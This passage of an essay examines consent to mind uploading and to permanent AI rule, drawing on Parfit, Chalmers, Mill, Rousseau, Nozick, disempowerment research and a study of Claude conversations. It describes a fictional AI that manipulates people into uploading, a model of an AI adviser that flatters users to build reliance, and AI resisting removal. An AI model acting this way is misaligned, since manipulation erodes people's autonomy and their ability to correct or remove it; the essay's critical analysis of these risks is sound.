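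Hanna could have written a stricter rule that required two requests a month apart, made sober and in front of another human being, and barred the AI from raising the subject again for ten years after a refusal. That would have saved Lars, and it would help a widow whose grief had eased by the second request. But the AI would then start working on how to get people to meet these conditions. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong has proposed adjusting an AI's rewards so that it gains as much from one answer as from the other and has no reason to push for either. This is hard to combine with a goal like CelestAI's, since she cares about how satisfied people are and can satisfy them much better once they upload. It might be more practical to have someone with no stake in the answer ask the question, and to keep the AI out of the conversation.

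Hanna's rule also cannot rely on people's contentment afterwards. CelestAI may alter an uploaded person's mind only with their consent. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony before he asks her to make him enjoy it. He then complains that she could have led him to this conclusion sooner, and realises that the miserable month was how she led him to it. He is happy from then on, but this is no evidence that he agreed to any of it freely.

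### What an informed yes would cover

An AI more considerate than CelestAI might ask Irene, who is 72 and has a few months to live, whether she would like to be uploaded. To make sure she understood the question, it would have to explain the procedure first.

In destructive uploading, a machine preserves the brain, cuts it into extremely thin slices, scans them and builds a simulation from the scans. In gradual uploading, surgeons or tiny machines replace the neurons a few at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, while the patient stays awake. In 2026, researchers were nowhere near doing either to a human. The FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons, in 2024, and the MICrONS project published one of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as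 many as the fly's. A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how strongly each connection acts, so it is not yet an emulation. Still, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's map to build a working model that predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

Irene will also want to know whether the person who wakes up in the computer will be her, and on this philosophers disagree.

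In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. In his view, having someone carry on the traveller's memories, character and plans matters much more than whether that someone is strictly the same person.

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, David Chalmers gave one argument that people would not survive uploading and one that they would. If a scan left Irene alive, the upload would clearly be somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying Irene would turn the upload into her. But if surgeons replaced one per cent of her brain each month, she would seem to survive every step, and there seems to be no reason why doing it faster would kill her. Chalmers concluded that gradual uploading is the safest kind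 and was reasonably confident that people would survive it.

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider denies that a mind is a program that can move from one machine to another, and argues that uploading would probably kill the person and leave at best a copy. She also thinks it is an open question whether the copy would be conscious. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, 54 per cent leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and 27 per cent towards the view that the person survives.

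Patients often consent under uncertainty, but reporting these figures to Irene would not put her in the same position. A surgeon who tells a patient that one in a hundred people dies during the operation is relying on records of earlier operations. No such records could help Irene, because the upload will remember her childhood and insist that she has survived, whether or not she has. Even a billion uploads saying the same would not settle whether people survive the process.

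If Irene agrees only to *move* into the computer, she hasn't agreed to die while the AI makes a replica of her, just as a kidney donor hasn't agreed to lose part of her liver. Whether the AI has her permission then depends on which theory of personal identity is true, and neither she nor the AI can find that out. If the AI goes ahead, it risks killing her without her consent.

She could avoid this problem by saying that she wants the procedure even if it kills her and someone very like her takes her place. To find out whether she means it, the AI could ask whether she would still agree if the upload woke up an hour before the machine destroyed her body, and she could talk to it. If the idea horrifies her, she was relying on a theory of identity that she may never have examined. If she would still willingly go ahead, she shares something like Parfit's view, and her consent covers the procedure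 whether or not she survives it.

Irene loses little if she is wrong, since she will die soon anyway. Her grandson Tom is 30 and healthy, and could lose fifty years. He might reason that even a 27 per cent chance of living 10,000 years is worth 2,700 years on average, far more than the fifty he would risk. This reasoning isn't obviously irrational, but an AI could outweigh any doubt by promising more years. Tom's enthusiasm may therefore show only that he was promised a large number. Like Ruth, who faced an AI that could argue either side, he would also need to hear the competing arguments from somebody else.

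### A choice that nobody can try first

Even if Irene were certain to survive, she could not know what she was choosing. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) compares such decisions to an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you that it's wonderful and that no human being can understand it. You would usually decide by imagining each future and picking the one you would value more, but that fails with a transformative experience. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what you would become.

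Her critics reply that we can rely on other people's reports. If 95 per cent of people like you are glad they became vampires, you have good reason to expect you will be glad too. This works fairly well for parenthood or emigration but badly for CelestAI's invitation, because uploading itself alters the people giving the reports. They can immediately walk on four legs, and they find ponies attractive. Their messages to friends outside also pass through CelestAI, whose aim is to get those friends to upload too.

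A person can validly consent to a transformative experience that she can't picture, provided that she knows she can't picture it and nobody has misled her about it. Otherwise, no woman could validly choose her first pregnancy. Uploading is a harder case because it can't be reversed. A woman who emigrates and hates her new country can fly home, but a destructive scan leaves no body to return to. CelestAI does let some uploaded people die if they ask, but only once she is convinced that dying would satisfy their values.

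Some people don't want a way out. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" gives its user any experiences she likes while her body floats in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that in his 1974 version she comes out every two years to choose the next programme, while in his 1989 version she stays for life. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the earlier version, 9 per cent of those who did not want to plug in gave reasons such as that getting out every two years would be depressing. But a way out also lets people renew their consent, because someone who could leave every two years and stays has agreed again, with experience of what she is agreeing to.

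Irene has a reason to prefer gradual uploading whichever theory of identity is right. Before each month's operation, the surgeons could ask her whether to continue, and she could stop with most of her brain intact. If she agreed to continue, that would show she had not changed her mind for an ordinary reason, such as boredom or fear. It would not prove that all was well, because she would keep saying she felt fine even if the artificial parts did the same job as the neurons but produced no experience.

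A headset could let her spend weeks in the game beforehand. She would learn whether she likes ponies, but not whether she would survive the upload or what she would want after the AI had adjusted her to life as a pony.

### Consent to being killed

If Schneider is right and Irene has agreed to both possibilities, the AI kills her with her consent. Philosophers who take rights seriously disagree about whether that consent makes the killing permissible.

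Immanuel Kant thought that it was not. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that a person who kills himself to escape suffering uses his own humanity merely as a means to a more bearable condition. He thought that a human being is not a thing, even to himself, so he has no authority to dispose of himself and none to give anyone else. This would rule out the AI's act however carefully it asked. But his argument fits Irene awkwardly, because she isn't trying to escape life. She hopes for much more of it, and she would be mistaken about what the procedure does rather than contemptuous of her own humanity.

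John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that each person is sovereign over his own body and mind, and that others may interfere only to prevent harm to someone else. He made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, arguing that society should not enforce the sale because the man would be using his freedom to give up that freedom. Death abolishes freedom too, so a critic could try to extend the exception to uploading. But an upload who survives under CelestAI's permanent control looks more like Mill's slave than a dead person does, because both the upload and the slave have to live with a decision they can no longer revise.

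Joel Feinberg offered a way to keep the right to life inalienable without making it a duty to live. In a 1978 essay on voluntary euthanasia, he treated a patient's request to die as a waiver, which she can take back at any time before the doctor acts. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he added that the graver and less reversible the harm someone agrees to, the more voluntary the agreement must be. Feinberg's position is the most plausible of the three for a theory based on claims, because it explains why killing Irene against her will would wrong her and why killing her at her considered request might not. It also removes the objection to killing everyone alive if they all consent voluntarily enough. Someone who still objected to eight billion uploads would have to agree with Kant that there are things a person may not do even to herself.

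Where the law permits assisted dying, it requires much more than consent. A Dutch doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and must consult an independent colleague. In Oregon, the patient must be an adult with six months or less to live, and must ask twice aloud and once in writing before two witnesses. Irene might qualify in Oregon, but Tom would not qualify in either place, however clearly he had thought about it. Lawmakers may believe that consent alone doesn't justify killing a healthy man. Or they may believe that it sometimes does, but that officials can't reliably tell when, and that anyone killed by mistake can't complain afterward. Uploading makes this second worry worse, because the only witness to Tom's state of mind would be an upload that the AI had made.

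A German case raised the same issue without involving illness. In 2001 Armin Meiwes killed and partly ate Bernd Brandes, who had answered his internet advertisement and asked him to do it. A court in Kassel convicted Meiwes of manslaughter in 2004 and sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that verdict in 2005, and in 2006 a court in Frankfurt convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life.

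Germany has a lesser offence of killing on request, with a maximum of five years, but it applies only if the victim's express and earnest request is what moved the killer to act. Meiwes had wanted for years to kill and eat somebody for his own sexual satisfaction, and had advertised for a man who would agree. The courts therefore held that Brandes's request had not moved him in the required sense. CelestAI fails the same test because she wants the upload first and then seeks the request. Her kinder motive would make no difference, because the test concerns where the plan came from. A dying woman who read about uploading and wrote to ask for it would be in a different position from Lars, because the plan would have come from her.

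CelestAI might try to avoid homicide law by having people press the button themselves. German law treats helping with a suicide differently from killing, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised assistance, holding that people have a right to end their own lives and to accept help that others offer. But the court tied this right to a free decision, and a man who presses the button after one drugged beer meets none of the conditions for one. He would have to know the relevant facts, be under no improper influence or pressure, and have settled on the decision firmly enough for it to last.

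### What people would choose

Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse his machine, and took this as a sign that people want contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the case. He asked roughly 70 students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives inside such a machine, then asked whether they would like to unplug. Some read that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, some that they were rich artists living in Monaco, and some read nothing about the life outside.

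About half stayed, even when a fortune was waiting for them in Monaco. If people simply preferred reality, most should have left. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, a preference for what one already has. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation.

Later experiments also found that the answer depends on how researchers set up the choice. In 2014 Weijers published results for Nozick's own case and for one about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Participants chose on the stranger's behalf, so neither option was the familiar one. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared plugging into a machine with taking a pill that would give similar experiences.

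| Study | What participants chose between | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine or ordinary life | 16% |
| Weijers | Machine or reality, for a stranger used to both | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine or ordinary life | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill or ordinary life | 53% |
| De Brigard | Staying in the machine or waking in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Staying or waking to an undescribed life | 46% |
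| De Brigard | Staying or waking as a rich artist | 50% |

Only about two dozen students saw each of De Brigard's versions, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent isn't meaningful. Leaving the machine might also have meant leaving behind everyone they knew, which is a good reason to stay and not a bias. Still, between a sixth and more than half of participants accepted an artificial life, depending on details that don't affect how real it would be. Iceman's game is more appealing than Nozick's machine in that people who upload know where they are and can meet others there, but less appealing in that they lose their bodies and possibly their lives.

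Michael Laakasuo and colleagues measured how strongly people condemned or approved of mind uploading, but not how many would agree to be uploaded. Kaj_Sotala (2018), in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, quotes their results from four studies with 952 participants. Older people, people who valued purity, and those more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. Science-fiction fans approved of it more, as did people who were anxious about death and those who condemned suicide.

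That last result suggests that people who approve of uploading see it as a way to avoid dying. The pattern of answers was also the same whether or not the body died in the story participants read. This is discouraging for informed consent, because the death of the body is what would make the procedure a killing if Schneider is right.

The same group surveyed another 1,007 people online. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports that people who were more inclined to manipulate others for their own ends approved of uploading more. Laakasuo told the site that there was practically no public discussion of the ethics of creating uploaded minds. The researchers also found that people who believed in an afterlife approved of uploading less. If approval predicts what people would do, a large share of old and religious people would refuse.

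Those surveys describe a world in which nobody has uploaded. If De Brigard is right that people prefer what is familiar, most would turn down the first invitation. But an AI can ask the same woman again fifteen years later, when her children are in the game and the shops on her street have closed.

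## Handing authority to AI by choice

People could also stay in their own bodies but hand more and more decisions to AI systems that decided better, until nobody could take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans could then remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's direction. Nobody would have to kill, sterilise or deceive anyone to bring this about. A rights-based objection therefore needs a claim that people can't give up, or can't give up for others.

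### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without any AI plotting to seize power. They argue that governments and companies serve people fairly well at present both because people can steer them deliberately, by voting or shopping elsewhere, and because these institutions need people to do the work. A government that ruins its workers collects less tax, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people's work.

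The nearest comparison is states that live off oil or other natural resources. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and police, which AI could also do.

The process might run like this in one country. A parcel company employs 10,000 drivers and sorters. When it tries to cut their pay, they strike, parcels pile up, and the managers give way within a week. Over the next ten years the company buys self-driving vans and sorting robots, because rivals that already use them charge less. It now employs 200 people, and if they strike, customers hardly notice.

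Other companies do the same. The finance ministry used to raise 100 billion a year, 60 billion of it from wages, so a month-long general strike cost it about 5 billion. Wages now bring in 6 billion and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, so the same strike would cost half a billion. The ministry starts to worry more about the companies than about the workers. It also lets an AI assess tax returns, which makes fewer mistakes than the inspectors did. But an inspector could have refused an order to harass a minister's opponents, or told a newspaper about it.

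Members of parliament then have to regulate an economy that moves too fast for them to follow. They ask one AI to draft the bills and another to summarise them, because the bills run to 4,000 pages. Unhappy voters vote the government out. The new ministers get their bills from the same systems and can't run the ministry without them, because the last inspectors left years ago.

Everyone in this story was entitled to make their decision, including the managers who bought vans and the parliament that took advice. But like the friends who stopped meeting on Fridays, none of them agreed to the result.

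Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while their living standards may still rise, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even what they need to live. Citizens might happily accept the first, but they would then depend on institutions with little reason to keep looking after them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) suggests how the change could become permanent. Institutions come to see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they remove it. People then get out of practice, and eventually they can't challenge the AI's decisions even if they want to. This is a plausible guess about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody has tested it.

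Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that hardly anyone in these scenarios fights back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed how societies used them. He expects conflict, organised opposition and sudden reversals. He seems right about the early years, since 10,000 drivers would resist the arrival of the vans. But the drivers can stop the company only while it still needs them, so people would have the most power to resist early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

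### What people already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for signs that individuals were giving up their own judgment to the chatbot. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. A smaller Claude model discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

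The researchers define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less faithful to her values. They mostly measured the potential for each, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values.

| Kind of potential | What it means | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
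|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts nobody else's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that should express their values | The user lets the AI decide in many areas of life | 0.018% |

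Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were also rare at the severe level, appearing in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked what to write to a partner, sent the AI's words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few regretted it and said the message had not sounded like them.

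The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the researchers can't say whether they caused the rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

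Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

The figures are rough. They cover one company's customers and treat each conversation separately, so the researchers could not see what most people did afterwards. The AI's severity rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard for such a rare event. If it wrongly marked even one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, the mistakes would outnumber the severe cases of reality distortion it reported. The figures could also be too low, because the first filter threw out about a tenth of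 the conversations it should have kept.

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deferring to an AI as a harm in itself. A woman who lets it plan her week may have accurate beliefs and get the week she wants. The study could not show whether she would be able to stop. Someone who had let an AI make her decisions for five years, and approved of every one, might not count as disempowered under the study's definition even if she could no longer manage without it.

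### An adviser whose user stops checking

An AI that only gives advice may still be able to take control of people, even though they are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. He gives the everyday example of a driver who starts asking an AI for directions. Because it is usually right, she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way on her own.

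In the model, ε is the share of the time that the user simply does what the adviser says. It changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser tries to maximize the user's approval. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, because a user who has stopped second-guessing the adviser rates the same answer more highly. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer or one that is slightly less helpful but builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user.

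In his worked example, a reliance-building message costs the adviser 0.1 units of approval. It also raises the user's reliance from 0 to 1 per cent, which earns 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before, and reliance doesn't fade. If the conversation lasts 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round brings in

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

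which is less than it costs. One more round raises the total to about 0.102, and flattery starts to pay. The same adviser that is harmless in 15-round conversations therefore cultivates dependence in 16-round ones.

If the relationship never ends, the adviser keeps this up for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time. In Oberman's example, the user wants to do a difficult task each round and the adviser recommends an easy one. She ends up abandoning the difficult task nearly half the time, though her goals haven't changed.

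Checking an AI adviser's messages one by one would not catch a user's gradual loss of control to it, because no single message does much. Limiting how much she can come to rely on the adviser would limit the control she loses. Wiping its memory every 15 rounds would remove its incentive to build that reliance. Neither measure would reverse harm already done, such as the sale of her house on bad advice. Wiping the memory would also take away the benefits of an adviser that remembers her.

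The model leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, and it doesn't cover changes in what people want. It also assumes that growing reliance makes people rate an AI more highly. The Claude study is consistent with this assumption, since users liked conversations in which they might be giving up their judgment, but it can't confirm it because it didn't follow the same users over time.

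### Selling oneself into slavery

Philosophers argued about consent to permanent rule centuries before AI. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius asked why a whole people may not submit to a king if a man may make himself someone's slave. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied with several arguments in "Slavery", a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762).

Rousseau argues that a slave at least gets his keep, but a king lives off his subjects, so people who gave themselves to a king would get nothing in return, and only a nation of madmen would do that. This argument fails against an AI ruler, because an AI could feed, house and cure everyone and need nothing from them. Rousseau also warns that peace and quiet are not enough, since people can live quietly in a dungeon, but an AI could offer much more than quiet.

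Rousseau then argues that an agreement with absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other is void, because a master who may demand everything owes the slave nothing in return. This argument applies to an AI with unlimited power. It is weaker against an AI that rules under a charter of citizens' rights, though if the AI also ran the courts, citizens would have no one else to complain to when it broke the charter.

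His third argument is that giving up liberty means giving up one's humanity, because a person with no freedom of will can't act morally at all. People ruled by an AI would probably keep some of that freedom. A woman could still decide whom to marry and whether to tell her sister the truth. She would lose her share of responsibility for her country's wars and prisons, which is a moral loss, but a much smaller one than a slave's.

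John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* that society normally leaves people's voluntary choices alone because a person's choice is evidence that what he chose is good for him, or at least bearable. A slave can't leave, so his staying is no such evidence, which is part of Mill's reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts. The same would be true of people under an AI they could not remove. If protest could achieve nothing, fifty years without it would be little evidence that they were content.

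Mill's argument against slavery contracts extends to whole societies better than his remedy, which is for courts to refuse to enforce them. If the courts refuse, the slave can walk away. But when a society hands its courts and police to the ruler, nobody is left to refuse enforcement, so the refusal has to come before the handover.

According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, however, Robert Nozick rejected inalienable rights and thought that a consistent ban on aggression would allow adults to enslave themselves by contract, as long as nobody forced them. On this view, a man who owns himself as he owns his house may sell either, and forbidding him to sell himself overrules his judgment about his own life.

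Other libertarians disagreed. In an essay on the Mises Institute's website, Murray Rothbard argues that nobody can surrender his own will by an enforceable contract, because a man who promises lifelong obedience still has to keep deciding whether to obey. The economist David Ellerman also defends inalienable rights. In 1982 he published a mock defence of Nozick under the name J. Philmore. He explains in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* that he wanted liberals to face the real arguments against voluntary slavery. He thinks those arguments also count against ordinary employment, which he calls self-rental.

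Rothbard seems right that a person can't transfer their will, but his argument doesn't protect a society, because a nation can lose control of its power stations, police and courts. Any rule against handing these over permanently therefore needs a reason other than impossibility.

Nozick's argument also doesn't justify AI rule over everyone. People can waive only their own claims, so the AI would have authority only over those who agreed to be ruled.

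### Delegation and alienation

Delegating a decision means letting someone else make it while keeping the power to take it back, as passengers do with a pilot. Alienating it means giving up that power too, and a person who sells himself into slavery alienates nearly everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction. It defines permanent disempowerment as requiring that people have no realistic way to restore their influence, so neither dependence nor a temporary loss of control qualifies.

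The wording of a law can be a poor guide to whether a handover of power is permanent. In 1660 the Danish estates accepted Frederick III as hereditary king, and he soon gained absolute power. The King's Law of 1665 forbade his successors to give any of it up. Yet in March 1848, after thousands of people marched through Copenhagen, Frederick VII agreed to give up absolute power, and Denmark had a constitution the following year. The handover was permanent in law, but kings had to rule through Danish officials and soldiers.

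Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 did the reverse. It allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament, but only for four years. By 1937 the Nazis had eliminated every other party, and parliament renewed the act.

Suppose a country lets an AI run its taxes, electricity and hospitals, and holds a vote every five years on whether to continue. The vote gives people a real way out only if four things are true:

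- Citizens can find out how well the AI is doing from someone other than the AI.
- The AI can't talk them into whatever result it wants, as the persuasion experiments suggest a skilled system might try to do.
- If they vote to stop, someone can cut off its access even if it resists.
- Enough people still know how to keep the lights on and the hospitals open.

The last condition is probably the easiest to lose without noticing. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) warns that a person can stay formally "in the loop" while gradually losing the ability to do anything useful there. It proposes that people keep the skills they need to question the system, supervise it and recover when it fails, rather than do everything themselves. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) recommends that institutions record where human judgment corrected the system and where dependence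 became too deep to explain in ordinary terms.

A country could also test whether it can still run without the AI. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and a government could hand its power grid to human operators for one week a year. This would be expensive and a little dangerous. But if the operators couldn't keep the grid running, everyone would learn that the next vote on the AI offered no real choice.

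Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Legislatures hand decisions to agencies that know more than they do but may drift from the goals they were given. The law sets out what a legislature may delegate and what procedures an agency must follow. In the United States, for example, courts can overturn an agency's decision if it acted arbitrarily. The comparison is useful, but court review relies on judges who can follow an agency's reasoning, and Caputo warns that people may not be able to understand an AI's decisions.

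Taking power back can be slow even when a country's institutions are in place. British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016, and the country left in January 2020. It had to recruit trade negotiators because European institutions had handled its trade policy since the 1970s. But it still had its own parliament, courts and police, and nobody tried to keep it in by force. A country that had let an AI replace all three would find it much harder to take power back.

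### Whether a majority can decide for everyone

Suppose 70 per cent of a country's voters choose to be governed permanently by an AI. Nadia is one of the 30 per cent who don't. She can't complain merely because she lost, since most of us think a vote binds those who lose it.

Majority rule binds people who lose a vote partly because they keep their say. If Nadia loses an ordinary election, she can try to change people's minds and win the next one. A vote to abolish all later votes removes that chance, so the usual defence of majority rule does not apply to it. On this view, the majority may delegate power to an AI for five years, but it may not permanently give away Nadia's share of that power, just as it may not sell her house.

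Someone might reply that Nadia's share was never worth much. In "The Tale of the Slave", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a slave whose master gradually softens and then hands his power to all of his 10,000 slaves except this one. The others eventually let him vote too, but his vote counts only if theirs are tied. Nozick asks at what point the man stopped being a slave. If Nadia is one voter among 50 million, she may lose very little when voting stops.

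But a vote has value beyond its chance of breaking a tie. While elections continue, Nadia's rulers know that she and others like her can remove them. Once elections end, she lives at the mercy of a ruler that nobody can remove, however kindly it treats her. The earlier example of the kind master who never gives orders showed the same difference between non-interference and non-domination. Oberman similarly measures a user's power by what she could still secure if the adviser turned against her.

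The majority have complaints too. Leo, who voted for the AI, has a disease that he believes only an AI-run health system could cure in time. Under Scanlon's test, his reason for rejecting human rule is at least as serious as Nadia's reason for rejecting AI rule, because he could die. But an AI that citizens could dismiss in five years would presumably provide a cure just as quickly. His complaint therefore supports delegation, and it supports alienation only if the AI could not do its work while people were free to remove it.

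Nadia could in principle move abroad if one country appoints an AI, but she has nowhere to go if the whole world does. It is also unclear who could make that decision for the whole world. Each member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so governments representing less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. A worldwide referendum would be fairer, but even a 90 per cent vote in favour would leave hundreds of millions of people in Nadia's position.

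Countries that refuse to hand authority to AI may not be able to keep refusing. If AI-run economies grow much faster than human-run ones, a government that keeps human officials could fall too far behind to defend itself. Its citizens may then accept rule by an AI because their neighbours left them no decent alternative. As with the patient whose only other option is death, that doesn't automatically void their consent, but it would be misleading to say that they freely chose to be ruled.

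### People born under the arrangement

Rousseau thought that even if a man could give away his own liberty, he could not give away his children's, because it belongs to them. He added that a government with unlimited power would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, in which case its power would no longer be unlimited. Rothbard made the same point and quoted the Virginia Declaration of Rights of 1776, under which people can't "by any compact, deprive or divest their posterity" of certain rights.

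This argument applies to AI better than any other in the old dispute. It doesn't depend on whether the AI rules well, and it holds even if Nozick is right about adults. Suppose Amara, born thirty years after a unanimous vote, objects to the AI's rule.

The nonidentity problem doesn't weaken Amara's complaint, because her complaint is about how others treat her now that she exists. Her parents might never have met under human rule, so she can't say that she would have been better off under it. But a child born into slavery may also owe her existence to the slave trader who brought her parents to the same plantation, and nobody thinks that this cancels her claim to be free.

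David Hume's 1748 argument against the claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country could also apply to Amara. He compared that claim to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Amara doesn't even have anywhere else to go.

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe an "autonomy trap", in which consenting to something now undermines a person's ability to direct her own life later. They are writing about personal data. A woman who agrees to share her financial history may help train a system that later refuses her a loan, an outcome she could hardly have foreseen. She may also be unable to withdraw her consent, because engineers can't easily remove her data's influence from a trained model. European data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy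 as giving it, and Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that AI companies can meet this standard.

If the argument works for a loan, it should apply with more force to appointing a ruler. But it needs narrowing, because people limit their own futures whenever they marry, have a child or take a mortgage, and few people think this makes their consent invalid. Such a commitment is objectionable when people could not see what they were giving up and cannot get it back. A vote for permanent AI rule fits that description well, since the voters would be guessing how the AI would behave in situations nobody had yet imagined.

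One reply is that constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them. No living American voted to ratify the Constitution of 1787. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5 per cent of the population, can block a change that everyone else wants. Thomas Jefferson thought it unjust to bind people this way and suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Few people have followed him, so perhaps Amara has no stronger complaint than an American born today.

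A democratic constitution mostly decides how later generations will govern themselves, whereas a charter of permanent AI rule would prevent them from governing at all. Germany's constitution even forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which limits what future voters can do in order to protect their right to vote.

The other difference is that people can break a constitution. The Articles of Confederation, America's first constitution, declared the union perpetual and allowed changes only if every state agreed. The convention of 1787 ignored this and wrote a replacement that needed approval from only nine of the thirteen states. It succeeded because the officials and citizens needed to defend the old rules accepted the new ones. An AI that enforced its own charter would not need anyone's cooperation, so Amara's generation could not replace the charter this way.

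A supporter of permanent rule could answer that such rule sometimes works only if it is permanent. If countries appoint a common AI to stop them from fighting each other with weapons that could kill everyone, a right to leave might bring the danger back. This is the best case for alienation, because permanent rule could protect the lives of the same children whose liberty it restricts. But it justifies only as much permanence as peace requires. The AI could control the weapons permanently and leave taxes, schools and courts to each generation. Alternatively, people could review its control of the weapons every 25 years, with a large majority needed to end it. Amara would then live under a rule that she had not chosen and could not easily change, roughly as Americans now live under their Constitution.
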